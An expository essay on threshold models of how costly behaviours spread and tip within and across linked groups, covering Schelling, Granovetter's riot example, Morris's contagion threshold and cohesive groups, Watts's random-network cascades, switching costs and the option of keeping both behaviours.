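# When a local tipping point becomes a global one: threshold-driven spread of costly behaviour across linked groups

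## What is a tipping point when a behaviour is costly?

A social tipping point is the share of adopters beyond which a behaviour spreads on its own. Sociologists, economists and network scientists look for such points in strikes, riots, new technologies and family planning, where a person's reasons for joining depend on how many others have joined. Many of these behaviours are costly to keep up and benefit a person only if others join in. The first worker to strike, for example, runs a much greater risk of dismissal than the thousandth. *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* (Schelling, 1973) opens with a hockey player who told *Newsweek* that it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but that he didn't wear one because the other players didn't.

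### The threshold as a ratio of cost to benefit

Take a person some of whose contacts have adopted a behaviour, and call their share x. By adopting too, the person gains a benefit of B times x and pays a running cost c, which falls due in every period the behaviour continues. A person who abstains gains nothing and pays nothing. Adopting therefore pays when

Bx − c > 0, or x > c/B.

A person's threshold, q, is the ratio c/B, which is the share of contacts who must have adopted for that person to break even by adopting. With a benefit B of 1 and a running cost c of 0.4, q is 0.4. Someone with ten contacts loses 0.1 per period by adopting when three of them have adopted, breaks even at four and gains 0.1 at five. Halving the cost lowers q as much as doubling the benefit does. If the cost exceeds the benefit, q is above 1 and adopting leaves the person worse off even when all their contacts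 have adopted.

A coordination game, in which people gain by matching each other, leads to the same rule. *Cascading Behavior in Networks* (Easley and Kleinberg, 2010) has each person choose between a new behaviour and an old one. Two linked people each receive *a* if both choose the new behaviour, *b* if both choose the old one, and nothing if they differ. When a share *p* of someone's contacts use the new behaviour, adopting it yields *a*·*p* per contact, and keeping the old one yields *b*(1 − *p*). The new behaviour is at least as good once *p* reaches *b*/(*a* + *b*). Setting *a* to 0.6 and *b* to 0.4 gives a threshold of 0.4 again.

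The new behaviour's advantage over the old is (a + b)p − b, which matches the earlier expression exactly, with a + b in place of B and b in place of c. The running cost can therefore be the value of staying compatible with people who still do things the old way, not only money or effort.

Easley and Kleinberg work through a six-person network with a = 3 and b = 2, which also puts the threshold at two-fifths. Two early adopters hold the new behaviour whatever their contacts do. Two of their neighbours each have two adopters among their three contacts, so they switch. The last two people each start with only one adopter among three contacts, but the first switches raise that to two, and they switch as well. A cascade is a process like this, in which each round of switching brings more people to their threshold. Easley and Kleinberg point out that the rule is short-sighted, because people respond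 to what their contacts are doing now and don't consider what they might do later. The rule also leaves out any one-off cost of switching.

### When abstaining always pays

None of this works if people enjoy the benefit without adopting. Suppose the behaviour cleans the air that everyone breathes. An adopter then receives Bx − c and an abstainer receives Bx, so the abstainer is ahead by c whatever x may be. In the running example everyone gets 0.6 if all adopt and nothing if none do, yet one person who drops out of full adoption gets almost 1. Schelling plots the payoffs to the two choices against the number of people adopting, and in this free-rider case the curves never cross. There is no threshold, and no number of early adopters will bring the others in by self-interest. (Cooperation can still spread under some conditions, but by another route.)

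If more than 40% of the population adopt, each adopter is better off than if nobody had. Schelling treats the smallest coalition that achieves this as an important feature of the situation. But the 40% threshold can be misleading, because every member would gain another 0.4 by leaving. The coalition therefore needs a contract or an enforcer to hold it together.

In the coordination case the curves do cross, and universal abstention and universal adoption both sustain themselves. The difficulty is getting enough people "over the hump", in Schelling's phrase. After that nobody has to police them, so a temporary push can be enough for a coordination problem, though it will be wasted on a free-rider problem.

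Many real behaviours probably lie between the two. If abstainers receive part of the benefit, s times x, the threshold becomes c/(B − s). In the running example, this is 0.5 when s is 0.2 and 0.8 when s is 0.5. It reaches 1 at s = 0.6, and beyond that the case is one of free-riding. Schelling noticed that adopters can be better off than if nobody had begun, even though each of them would do better still to quit. In the example, this happens when s is 0.2 and adoption is between 40% and 50%.

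He also noticed that whether a group has a tipping point can depend on its size. When the number of adopters matters rather than their share, a group may be too small to reach the number needed for the behaviour to sustain itself, even if every member joins. The same behaviour would have a tipping point in a larger group.

### Granovetter's crowd

So far everyone has had the same threshold, but people differ in what they gain and what they risk. The sociologist Granovetter (1978) showed how much those differences matter in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*. He defined a threshold much as above, as the number or proportion of others who must act before the benefits of acting exceed the costs for a given person. His example was a riot, which becomes safer to join as it grows.

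In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to join. Those two are enough for the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the first person still breaks the window but nobody joins, although the average threshold has only risen from 49.5 to 49.51. Granovetter imagined newspapers reporting "a crowd of radicals" in the first case and "a demented troublemaker" among solid citizens in the second.

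*Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) gives the general condition for a cascade to reach everyone. At each level of participation L below the full group, more than L people must have thresholds of L or less. The altered crowd fails at L = 1, because only one person in it has a threshold that low. Average enthusiasm is a poor guide to whether a cascade will happen. A hundred people with thresholds of 1 are far keener on average than Granovetter's crowd, but none of them will act, because each needs someone else to go first.

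Such gaps can arise by chance. Granovetter imagined a city in which 1% of people hold each threshold from 0 to 99, and drew crowds of 100 from it at random. About 37% of those crowds contain nobody willing to start, and another 14% contain one person who will start but nobody who will follow, so at most one person riots in just over half of them. *Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) gives a formula for the probability of each outcome when a single instigator is certain to be present. In a crowd of 100, the instigator has a 37% chance of staying alone and a 1% chance of being joined by everyone. On average, about 12 people take part.

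Real people don't follow their thresholds this exactly. Macy and Evtushenko let each person act with a probability that rises steeply around the threshold, so that people sometimes act early or hold back. With an average error rate of about 3%, most of the unpredictability disappeared, because one person acting too soon is enough to restart a cascade stuck at a gap. The fate of a movement should therefore rarely depend on one individual, though the distribution of thresholds still matters.

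### Where adoption comes to rest

The horizontal axis of the diagram shows x, the share of people who have adopted so far. The adoption curve plots F(x), the share of people whose thresholds are x or lower. If x have adopted in this period, F(x) will have adopted in the next. The diagonal marks the points where the two shares are equal. Adoption grows where the curve lies above the diagonal, shrinks where it lies below, and stays the same where they meet.

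A resting point, where the curve meets the diagonal, is stable if the curve passes from above the diagonal to below it. A few extra adopters then take the group into the region where adoption shrinks, and a few defections take it into the region where adoption grows, so the group returns to the resting point either way. If the curve passes from below the diagonal to above it, the resting point is unstable, because a small gain leads to further gains and a small loss to further losses. This unstable point is the tipping point. Fontanari tests stability by slope. A resting point is stable if the curve is flatter than the diagonal there and unstable if it is steeper.

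When everyone has a threshold of 0.4, the curve stays at zero up to 0.4 and then jumps to 1. The stable points are no adoption and full adoption, and the tipping point between them is 0.4, the same as q. If the running cost instead varies from person to person, spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, the average threshold is still 0.4, but the curve crosses the diagonal at one-third, so the group tips at a lower level of adoption.

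The tipping point is one-third of the group if adopters can give the behaviour up. If the early adopters are a random set who keep it up regardless of what others do, any share above 20% is enough. Starting from 25%, adoption then rises to 34%, 52%, 85% and finally 100%. If everyone had the same threshold, the group would need 40% in either case. Varied thresholds lower the tipping point because people with low thresholds adopt first, which brings adoption up to the level the others need.

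The diagram also shows why Granovetter's crowd was so fragile. With one person at each threshold, the curve runs along the diagonal, where nothing amplifies a gain or corrects a loss, so a single gap in the thresholds is enough to stop the riot from spreading. A more ordinary distribution can be just as sensitive to small changes. Granovetter took 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve around 25 and varied only the spread. As the standard deviation increases to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rises gradually to about six; just past that point, it jumps to nearly 100. Granovetter could see no obvious sociological reason for so large a jump, but on the diagram the low stable point and the tipping point have merged and disappeared.

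Such accidents do not always average out in large populations. *Exact Scaling Theory of Social Tipping Phenomena in Finite Populations* (2026) analyses cascades started by a fixed fraction of the population and finds that adoption can end at either of two large-scale outcomes, however large the population grows.

### How a network spreads thresholds out

Although the adoption curve is based on everyone watching the whole population, people mostly watch those they know. Granovetter saw that this changes the proportion of rioters a person responds to. Someone with a threshold of 50% will not join when 48 of 100 people are rioting and everyone counts equally. Now suppose that 20 of the 100 are friends, 15 of those friends are among the rioters, and each friend counts double. The person in effect sees 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, and joins.

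In *A network-based microfoundation of Granovetter's threshold model for social tipping*, Wiedermann, Smith and colleagues (2020) asked how a spread of thresholds could arise. They simulated 100,000 people linked at random, with an average of ten contacts each. Some were certain to act, some would never act, and the rest would act once the share of their contacts who had acted exceeded a threshold that was the same for everyone. Yet the thresholds an outside observer would infer, as shares of the whole population, varied widely.

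Suppose 20% of the population, scattered at random, have adopted, and everyone has a threshold of 0.4, meaning they adopt once more than 40% of their contacts have. A person with two contacts needs one of them to have adopted, and the chance of that is 36%. A person with ten contacts needs five, and the chance of that is about 3%. The person with two contacts will therefore usually adopt long before the other, though both are equally willing. Wiedermann and colleagues also remark that someone who joins late may be at the edge of the network rather than reluctant. Inferring attitudes from the order in which people in a village or an office adopted therefore risks mistaking a person's position in the network for reluctance.

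With the common threshold at 0.4, they found that final adoption jumps from low to high when those certain to act make up somewhere between 15% and 22% of the population, provided that roughly half or more are open to the behaviour at all. This share is well below 40%, as expected when some people are committed and effective thresholds vary. After the jump, adoption stays high even if the committed minority shrinks somewhat.

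These results come from a network with no groups. Links form at random, so the adopters a person knows are scattered through the population. Wiedermann and colleagues leave networks closer to real societies for later work. Real societies consist largely of groups such as villages, firms, congregations and circles of friends.

### Two linked groups

In 1978 Granovetter began to consider how behaviour spreads across linked groups. He cited a study of the 1965 Watts riot that counted more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days, and he suggested that family planning in Korean villages, with some migration between them, followed the same patchy pattern. He had no general result, but he suspected that a little movement between clusters could sometimes spread a behaviour more than a lot of movement would, because people who leave an active cluster may reduce participation there below the level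 that keeps the others involved.

Two groups of equal size are enough to show the problem. Everyone has a threshold of 0.4, and one in ten of each person's contacts belongs to the other group, so the cross-group share, μ, is 0.1. The behaviour starts in one group, East, while nobody in the other, West, has adopted it.

East's local tipping point, the share of adopters above which the rest of the group follows, is about 44%. It is higher than 40% because a tenth of each member's contacts are in West and have not adopted, so 0.9 times the share of adopters in East must exceed 0.4. Once East passes that point, all its members adopt. They then continue because 90% of each member's contacts are adopters.

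People in West see 10% adoption but need to see more than 40% before they adopt, so they do nothing. The behaviour has stopped spreading even though half of the whole population has adopted it, more than the 40% threshold. If the same number of adopters had been spread evenly over both groups, everyone would have seen 50% adoption and followed.

The global tipping point is the share of adopters in the whole population above which nearly all groups end up adopting. In this example it is 40% if the adopters are scattered evenly, but even 50% is not enough if they all live in East. The number of adopters alone therefore doesn't determine whether a behaviour will spread everywhere, and success where it began doesn't guarantee that it will. In a larger example from Easley and Kleinberg, with seventeen people and a threshold of two-fifths, two early adopters lead five others to adopt in three steps,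 but the remaining ten never do. They also show that raising the new behaviour's payoff from 3 to 4 lowers the threshold to one-third, which allows the behaviour to spread to all seventeen.

The distribution of thresholds determines whether one well-mixed group tips. It is harder to say how many ties between groups are needed, where those ties must be, and what each group must have at stake for one group's tipping to cause the next to tip.

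## When does a tightly knit group keep a new behaviour out?

West kept the behaviour out because its members mostly deal with one another. Morris (2000) proved in *Contagion* that only groups like West can stop a behaviour from spreading when people follow the threshold rule. He also proved an upper limit on the threshold at which a behaviour can spread from a small start.

### Spreading from a small start

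Morris assumes an infinite population in which each person has a limited number of contacts and a chain of contacts joins any two people. Ties run both ways, and people must use the same behaviour with all their contacts. A finite set of people starts with the new behaviour. In each period, a person adopts it if at least a share q of their contacts had adopted it in the period before. Assuming an infinite population is convenient because any finite starting set is then a vanishingly small share of it, but Morris notes that similar results hold for large finite populations.

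The contagion threshold of a network is the highest q at which some finite set of people can spread the behaviour to everyone. Above this threshold, no finite set can do so.

In the simplest network, a line, each person has a contact on either side. If q is 1/2 or less, one adopting contact is enough, so two neighbours who start will gain one recruit at each end in every period. If q is above 1/2, nobody adopts until both contacts have. The contagion threshold of the line is therefore 1/2. On a square grid where people have four contacts, someone just outside a straight front of adopters sees one adopter in four, and the contagion threshold is 1/4. Adding the four diagonal neighbours raises it to 3/8, since three of the eight contacts now lie behind the front. If people know everyone within two steps in each direction, which gives them 24 contacts, the threshold is 5/12.

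A behaviour with the running example's threshold of 0.4 can spread along the line and across the grid with 24 contacts, but not across the grids with four or eight. Spread depends more on the share of contacts on the adopters' side of the front than on the number of contacts.

### Why cohesive groups are the only obstacle

Morris defines a group's cohesion as the smallest share of contacts that any member has inside the group. If the least attached member has 80% of their contacts inside, the cohesion is 80%. A stretch of a thousand people on the line has a cohesion of only one half, because the person at each end has one of their two contacts outside it.

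Suppose nobody in a group has adopted and every member has more than 1 − q of their contacts inside it. Each member then sees less than q adoption even if the whole outside world has adopted. Nobody goes first, so the next period looks the same to them, and so does every period after that. (A member with exactly 1 − q inside would be indifferent. Morris has indifferent people adopt, while under a stricter rule they stay out. The difference matters only when contacts can divide in exactly that ratio, such as two out of five when q is 0.4.)

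Only a cohesive group can stop a cascade. If adopters keep the behaviour, then when the cascade ends, each person who never adopted has less than a fraction q of their contacts among the adopters, or they would have adopted too. More than 1 − q of their contacts are therefore other people who never adopted, so the non-adopters form a group cohesive enough to block the behaviour.

The argument assumes that early adopters don't give up, but Morris lets them reconsider like everyone else. He shows that this doesn't change the contagion threshold, although the starting group may have to be larger. The order in which people reconsider also makes no difference, except when q equals the contagion threshold.

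A group can be cohesive in this sense even if no two of a person's contacts know each other. In an endless hierarchy where each manager's only contacts are four subordinates and one superior, any manager and everyone below them form a group with 80% cohesion, because the manager has four of five contacts inside the group and everyone else has all of theirs inside. A behaviour with a threshold above 20% therefore can't enter the group from the top.

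### The bound of one half

No network has a contagion threshold above one half. Morris proves this by counting the ties between adopters and non-adopters. The count starts finite because a finite group of initial adopters has finitely many contacts. Suppose the threshold q is 0.6 and someone with ten contacts adopts. At least six of those contacts had already adopted, so at least six ties leave the count and at most four enter it. The count therefore falls by at least two, and because it can't fall below zero, adoption must eventually stop.

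When the threshold q is above one half, each new adoption reduces the number of ties between adopters and non-adopters by at least one. That number can't fall below zero, so the cascade must end after a finite number of adoptions. If everyone has ten contacts, a hundred early adopters have at most 1,000 ties to non-adopters. At a threshold of 0.6, each new adoption reduces that number by at least two, so at most 500 more people can adopt, whatever the shape of the network.

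The bound applies even to behaviours that would benefit everyone. With a benefit of 1 and a running cost of 0.6, each person is 0.4 better off under full adoption than under no adoption, yet no small group can bring about full adoption by example alone.

Some networks come close to the bound, and Morris gives two conditions that together are enough for this. The first is that the number of people within k steps of someone grows more slowly than exponentially. The second is that people far from the start all have roughly the same share of their contacts on the side nearer the start. The first condition matters because a behaviour that spreads fast at first reaches people who have little to do with one another. Each of them then sees few adopters, and the spread stops, as happens in the hierarchy.

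### Groups of five

Suppose people live in groups of m, and each person knows the other m − 1 members of their group and one person in another group. Each person then has m contacts. When one person's outside contact adopts the behaviour, 1/m of that person's contacts have adopted. If the threshold q is higher than 1/m, nobody in the group adopts. If q is lower, the person adopts. Every other member then has at least one adopter among their m contacts, so the rest of the group adopts in the next period. The behaviour then spreads to other groups in the same way.

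The contagion threshold is therefore 1/m. Groups of five keep out any behaviour with a threshold above 20%, so the running cost in the example would have to fall from 0.4 to 0.2 before the behaviour could spread from group to group. For groups of fifty, it would have to fall to 0.02. At 0.4 the behaviour can spread only between groups of two, and linking pairs in this way produces the same line as before.

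Adding ties to more groups can make it harder for a behaviour to enter a group. In Morris's own version, the groups are in a row, and each person has one contact in the group on either side. With groups of five, a person next to a group that has adopted has one adopter among six contacts, about 17%, because the contact on the far side hasn't adopted yet.

The blocking group can also be larger than any single group on the map. If the groups on both sides of a group of five have adopted, each of its members has two adopters among six contacts, so they adopt too at a threshold of 0.3. Two neighbouring groups that have both stayed out would not adopt at that threshold, because each of their members has five of six contacts within the pair.

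It might seem that a thin scattering of early adopters across the whole population would get round this. On the square grid it probably does. Morris cites a result by Lee and Valentinyi suggesting that scattered early adopters, however rare, raise the highest workable threshold from one quarter to one half. They don't help at all with the row of groups. If early adopters are rare, some neighbouring pairs of groups will contain none, and those pairs stay out for good. The grid has no small groups of this kind, as every finite set of people on it has someone with at least half of their contacts outside. (A large share of early adopters is another matter, and a later section takes it up.)

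### Holding a convention of one's own

A group that has adopted the behaviour also has to keep it going while its neighbours do without it. In *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017), Jackson and Storms give two conditions for a group to hold a convention of its own. Each member must have at least a share q of their contacts inside the group, or they will give the behaviour up. Everyone outside must have less than a share q of their contacts inside the group, or they will adopt it too. East meets both conditions at q = 0.4, since its members have 90% of their contacts in East and people in West have 10% of theirs there.

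In the network of five-person groups with one outside contact each, any single group can differ from all the others when q is above 20% but no higher than 80%. At 20% or below, the new behaviour spreads from that group to the rest. Above 80%, its members can't sustain the behaviour unless their outside contacts have it too, so the old behaviour returns through those contacts. Morris found that the same symmetry holds in general if the number of people within reach grows slowly with distance. Both behaviours can then coexist at every q from the contagion threshold to one minus that threshold.

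Jackson and Storms call a set of people an atom if they behave alike in every stable pattern of adoption. Suppose k members of a five-person group have adopted and the rest haven't. An adopter has at most k adopting contacts, counting the other k − 1 inside the group and perhaps the one outside, while a non-adopter has at least k. For both to be content, k/5 would have to be both at least the threshold q and below it, which is impossible. The group therefore adopts as a whole or not at all. For thresholds between 20% and 80%, each group is an atom, and outside that range the entire network is a single atom.

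Identifying the communities that matter therefore requires knowing the behaviour's threshold as well as who knows whom. Villages that act as separate communities when the threshold is 0.4 may act as a single community when it is 0.1.

Observed behaviour also narrows down the threshold q. In a stable pattern, q must be higher than the largest share of adopting contacts that any non-adopter has, and no higher than the smallest share that any adopter has. Jackson and Storms estimate thresholds from smoking in schools and from the split in a karate club. Such estimates need care because pupils who smoke may choose friends who smoke, which would produce a similar pattern even without any influence between them.

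### One easily persuaded member

A single member with a lower threshold can let the behaviour into a group. Suppose groups have four members, again with one outside contact each. If everyone has a threshold of 0.4, the group keeps the behaviour out, because a member whose outside contact has adopted sees adoption in only 25% of their contacts. If one member instead has a threshold of 0.2, that member adopts when their outside contact does. Any of the other three whose outside contact has also adopted then sees two adopters among four contacts, or 50%, and adopts too. The group's average threshold has fallen only from 0.4 to 0.35. When thresholds vary, a group is certain to keep the behaviour out only if each member has enough contacts inside the group to stay below their own threshold even when all their outside contacts adopt.

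*Network Threshold Games* (Langtry, Taylor and Zhang, 2026) shows how to convert any mixture of thresholds into a single threshold of 1 by weighting the ties. If someone needs four adopting contacts, each contact counts for a quarter, and if someone needs only one, each contact counts in full. Each person adopts when their adopting contacts add up to at least 1. The largest set of people who could sustain the behaviour can be found by starting with everyone adopting and removing anyone whose remaining ties add up to less than 1. Each removal may leave others short, so the process repeats until nobody else has to be removed. Network scientists call the remaining set a core.

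If nobody has adopted at the start and people respond step by step, adoption settles at the smallest stable set of adopters. In the groups of four with a common threshold of 0.4, the smallest stable set is empty and the largest is the whole population. Cohesion explains why people who react only to what others are doing now stay at the smallest set.

People who look ahead may do better. Langtry and colleagues show that, for a standard form of payoffs, people who decide one after another and foresee how later movers will respond end up at the largest stable set, whatever order they move in. That is a lot of foresight to expect. Each person would have to know the network and everyone else's thresholds, and trust the others to reason equally well. (Members who can agree to switch together need less of it, as a later section explains.)

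### One adopter in a random network

Morris asks whether some well-chosen starting group can spread the behaviour to everyone. Watts (2002), in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks*, asks what happens when one randomly chosen person adopts it in a large network with random ties. He counts a cascade as global if it reaches a fixed fraction of the network, however large the network is.

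In such a network, if people have few contacts compared with the size of the population, the first adopter's contacts almost never know each other, so each sees only one adopter. Someone with k contacts therefore adopts only if 1/k is at least the threshold q. Watts called such people vulnerable. If q is 0.4, only people with one or two contacts are vulnerable.

For the cascade to grow, each vulnerable person who adopts must on average bring in more than one other. Let p(k) be the share of people with k contacts, v(k) the chance that such a person is vulnerable, and z the average number of contacts. Following a random tie leads to a person with k contacts with probability k·p(k)/z, because people with more contacts are at the end of more ties. If that person is vulnerable, the behaviour can pass on through the other k − 1 ties. A single adopter can therefore start a global cascade when

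Σ k(k − 1) v(k) p(k) / z > 1.

The left-hand side is the average number of further vulnerable people that each vulnerable person reaches. Adding contacts increases k(k − 1), the number of ways the behaviour can spread onward, but reduces v(k), the chance that one adopter is enough to make a person adopt.

With a threshold of 0.18, which Watts used for many of his simulations, people with up to five contacts are vulnerable. If ties form independently at random, the left-hand side is 0.5 when people average half a contact each, 1.9 at three contacts, 0.9 at six and 0.1 at ten. Global cascades are possible only when the average is between about 1 and 5.8 contacts. Below that range the network is too fragmented for the behaviour to spread widely, and above it most people have too many contacts for one adopter to change their behaviour. Someone with ten contacts, one of whom has adopted, is in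 the same position as a member of West.

With the running example's threshold of 0.4, no single adopter can start a global cascade on this kind of network, because the left-hand side is at most 0.37 at every density. Such a cascade is possible at some density only if the threshold is 25% or lower. On the line, however, a behaviour with a threshold of 0.4 can spread without limit because everyone has exactly two contacts.

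Near the lower limit, cascades come in all sizes, with larger ones steadily rarer. Near the upper limit, almost every attempt fails immediately, but the rare success reaches nearly everyone. Once the vulnerable people have adopted, others see several adopters and follow, and the many ties spread the behaviour almost everywhere. In one set of 1,000 trials on networks of 1,000 people with 6.14 contacts on average, Watts saw a single global cascade (the limit is slightly blurred in small networks). A population can therefore resist hundreds of attempts and then adopt the behaviour after one that looked no different.

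### The supply of very low thresholds

Watts found that global cascades were possible over a wider range of network densities when people's thresholds varied, and over a narrower range when their numbers of contacts were very unequal. Someone with a low threshold is easy to persuade and may still have many contacts to persuade in turn, whereas someone who is easy to persuade because they have few contacts can't pass the behaviour far.

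Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal (2026), in *Interplay Between Network Heterogeneity and Activation Thresholds in Global Cascades*, varied both at once and found that the effect of adding ever more contacts depends on how many people have thresholds close to zero. Suppose the share of people with thresholds below some small value x is proportional to x raised to the power α. A person with k contacts is vulnerable with a probability proportional to 1/k^α, and can pass the behaviour on to about k others. If α is below 1, the extra ties outweigh the lost vulnerability, so giving people more contacts keeps helping the behaviour spread, however many they already have. If α is above 1, more contacts eventually hinder the spread. If α equals 1, the two effects balance, and the average threshold determines whether dense networks remain open to cascades.

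Three populations with an average threshold of 0.4 show how much the distribution of thresholds matters. If everyone's threshold is 0.4, a single adopter cannot start a global cascade at any density. The same is true if thresholds are spread evenly between 0.2 and 0.6, since nobody with more than five contacts is vulnerable. But if they are spread evenly between 0 and 0.8, α is 1 and each adoption in a dense network leads to about 1.25 more. Global cascades then become possible once people average about five contacts, and remain possible at any higher average.

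Meador-Woodruff and Ghoshal distinguish two causes when more contacts hinder spread. People with very low thresholds may be too scarce, or people with few contacts may be disappearing as the network gains connections. The second cause takes over when α passes a certain value, which is higher when poorly connected people disappear faster. Beyond that value, making very low thresholds even rarer no longer changes how quickly the chance of onward spread falls as contacts increase. The exact value is specific to the family of networks they chose.

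Their formula gives the conditions under which a vanishingly small start can lead to a global cascade, but not how likely one is or how large it will be. They also assume that a person's threshold is unrelated to their number of contacts, and that short loops of acquaintance are rare. The second assumption is harder to accept for villages or firms. Two adopters in a village probably have friends in common, who may reach their thresholds because they see both of them. That almost never happens early in a cascade in these random networks, which also have hardly any small cohesive groups that the behaviour could take over or that could stop it.

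## How do switching costs change the share needed?

So far, we have assumed that people can change their behaviour, and change back, for free. In practice, they often face a switching cost, a one-off cost on top of the running cost. A farmer who takes up a new crop has to buy different machinery, and an office that changes its software has to retrain its staff.

### One threshold becomes two

Let k be the switching cost, and suppose people expect to keep their choice for T periods, so the switching cost is k/T per period. A non-adopter gains by switching if Bx − c > k/T, so the adoption threshold is (c + k/T)/B. If switching back has the same cost, an adopter will tolerate a loss of up to k/T per period before giving up. The abandonment threshold, the share below which adopters give up, is therefore (c − k/T)/B.

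In the running example, the benefit is 1 and the running cost is 0.4. If k is 1.5 and T is 10 periods, switching costs 0.15 per period, so the adoption threshold is 0.55 and the abandonment threshold is 0.25. Someone with ten contacts adopts when six of them have adopted, but abandons the behaviour only when that number falls to two. The thresholds depend on T as much as on k. With the same k, switching costs 0.05 per period over thirty periods, and the thresholds are 0.45 and 0.35. Over two periods it costs 0.75 per period, and nobody adopts even if all their contacts have.

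The two thresholds can be different distances from 0.4. If the machinery is expensive to buy but costs nothing to scrap, the adoption threshold rises to 0.55, while adopters still give the machinery up when the share falls to 0.4.

This analysis assumes that people expect their contacts' present choices to last for all T periods. That assumption mattered little when people could undo a mistake in the next period, but it matters more when a switch costs 1.5. A person with six adopting contacts out of ten expects to gain 0.2 in each of ten periods, which covers the cost with 0.5 to spare. If two of those contacts give up after the first period, the person gains 0.2 once and nothing afterwards, and ends up 1.3 worse off. Conversely, someone with only five adopting contacts would switch at once if they expected the other five to follow in the next period.

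### Between the two thresholds

In a well-mixed population, where everyone sees the same share of adopters, nobody switches while that share is between 25% and 55%. Without the switching cost, adoption starting at 39% would collapse, and adoption starting at 41% would spread to everyone. With the cost, neither changes. If a campaign raises adoption from zero to 50% and then stops, adoption stays at 50% and does not cascade. Once everyone has adopted, opponents would have to bring adoption below 25% to reverse it.

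Gentile, Paccagnan and colleagues (2019), in *The Nash Equilibrium with Inertia in Population Games*, prove a general version of this for any number of options. Every equilibrium without switching costs remains a resting point when they are added, and usually many more appear. One of their examples has three options, each of which becomes less attractive as more people choose it, as a district does for taxi drivers. This example has one equilibrium without switching costs and a region of resting points with them. Switching costs can therefore hold a population in place even when people have no wish to match one another.

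Linked groups can therefore keep behaving differently even when they are fully mixed. Suppose everyone in East has adopted and nobody in West has, and the cross-group share μ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, so that people have as many contacts in the other group as in their own. Everyone now sees 50% adoption. With a single threshold of 0.4, West would adopt. With a threshold of 0.55 for adopting and 0.25 for abandoning, nobody in either group changes.

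Switching costs can also prevent spread from a small start. No network has a contagion threshold above one half, so a behaviour with an adoption threshold of 0.55 can't spread from a finite group to everyone on any network. In the running example, any switching cost above 0.1 per period rules out such spread on every network. On the grid where people have 24 contacts, which has a contagion threshold of 5/12, a cost of 0.02 per period is enough.

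The old behaviour can't return from a small start either, because an adopter goes back to it only when more than 75% of their contacts use it. Without switching costs, the thresholds for the two behaviours add up to 1, so at least one of them is always low enough for that behaviour to spread on some network. Here they add up to 1.3 and both are above one half, so a small group can't displace whichever behaviour is established first.

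### Who stays put on a network

Large numbers of scattered early adopters are a different case. In *Percolate or die*, Roca, Draief and Helbing (2011) simulated two competing options among 10,000 people linked at random. In one set of simulations, the options were equally good, everyone had nine contacts, and the switching cost was 0.25 in either direction. In a well-mixed population, any split that gave the smaller option at least 25% would have persisted. On the network, the smaller option needed to start with about 36% to survive.

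The difference arises because people on a network see different shares among their contacts. Suppose the smaller option starts at 30%, and its users keep it if at least three of their nine contacts use it too. They have 2.7 such contacts on average, but about 46% of them have fewer than three and leave. Only about 0.4% of the majority have fewer than three contacts who share their option and so switch to the smaller one. The smaller option's share therefore falls from 30% to about 16% in a single round. Each user who leaves also reduces the number of like-minded contacts that other users have, so some of them may leave too.

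An option survives if enough of its users keep using it. Each of them needs at least three contacts who also keep using it, and so does each of those contacts. Random networks have hardly any small groups that meet this condition, so either the people who stay with the option form one connected cluster across a large part of the network, or no one stays. Physicists call the formation of such a cluster "percolation". Roca and colleagues found that a mixed population lasts only if both options have such a cluster. If only one does, everyone ends up with that option.

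When one option is better, a network can greatly reduce the share of people who must start with it before the rest follow. In another set of simulations, people had six contacts, the better option had a threshold of 0.25 and the switching cost was 0.2. The share needed was about 20% on the network, compared with more than 45% in a well-mixed population. Users of the better option keep it if at least one contact also uses it, while users of the worse option switch once three of their six contacts use the better one. When 20% start with the better option, about a tenth of the others have at least three such contacts by chance. They outnumber the early users who give up the better option because none of their contacts use it.

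In the running example, if everyone has ten contacts and a random 40% of people have adopted, the same arithmetic gives about 43% adoption after the first round, whereas a well-mixed population would stay at 40%. Switching costs therefore don't necessarily raise the share needed as much on a network as in a well-mixed population. Roca and colleagues also let people choose with some randomness. Moderate randomness changed little, and larger amounts favoured the better option.

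Tightly knit groups can hold out without belonging to a large cluster, and switching costs also allow them to split into adopters and non-adopters. In the five-person groups where each member has one outside contact, either everyone adopted or no one did for any single threshold between 20% and 80%. With a threshold of 55% for adopting the behaviour and 25% for keeping it, two members can keep it while the other three do without, provided that the two adopters' outside contacts have adopted and the other three's haven't. Each of the five then has two adopters among five contacts, or 40%, which is enough for an adopter to continue but too few for a non-adopter to start.

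### Keeping both behaviours

People can sometimes avoid the choice by keeping both behaviours, as those who live near a language border often speak both languages. *The role of compatibility in the diffusion of technologies through social networks* (Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2007) adds this option to Morris's model at an extra cost, r, which a person incurs in every period in which they keep both. The model includes this running cost but no switching cost.

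On a line, intermediate costs of keeping both behaviours stop the new one from spreading, while lower and higher costs let it spread. In one version of the running example, two people get 0.6 if they both use the new behaviour and 0.4 if they both use the old one, averaged over a person's contacts. Someone next to the adopters has one contact with each behaviour, so they get 0.3 from the new behaviour alone, 0.2 from the old one alone, and 0.5 − r from both, where r is the cost of keeping both. If r is above 0.2, they switch to the new behaviour alone, the next person faces the same choice, and the cascade continues.

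If r is below 0.2, this person keeps both behaviours. The next person along has one contact with both behaviours and one with only the old, and using the old behaviour with each gives a total of 0.4. Adding the new behaviour gives 0.5 − r, which is better only if r is below 0.1. If it is, each person in turn adds the new behaviour, and those behind them drop the old one once all their contacts can use the new. If r is between 0.1 and 0.2, the cascade stops at the first person who keeps both, because the next person can still use the old behaviour with them and so has no reason to change.

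*A note on general epidemic region for infinite regular graphs* (Yu and Choi, 2019) describes how the contagion threshold varies with r. On the line, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/3 as r rises from zero to 1/6, then rises back to 1/2 when r reaches 1/4. An established technology may therefore be safest when using it alongside a newcomer is possible but somewhat inconvenient. Immorlica and colleagues found cases in which the established technology survives only if the cost of using both falls within a narrow middle range. They also found that two firms can gain by making their products partly compatible to keep out a third.

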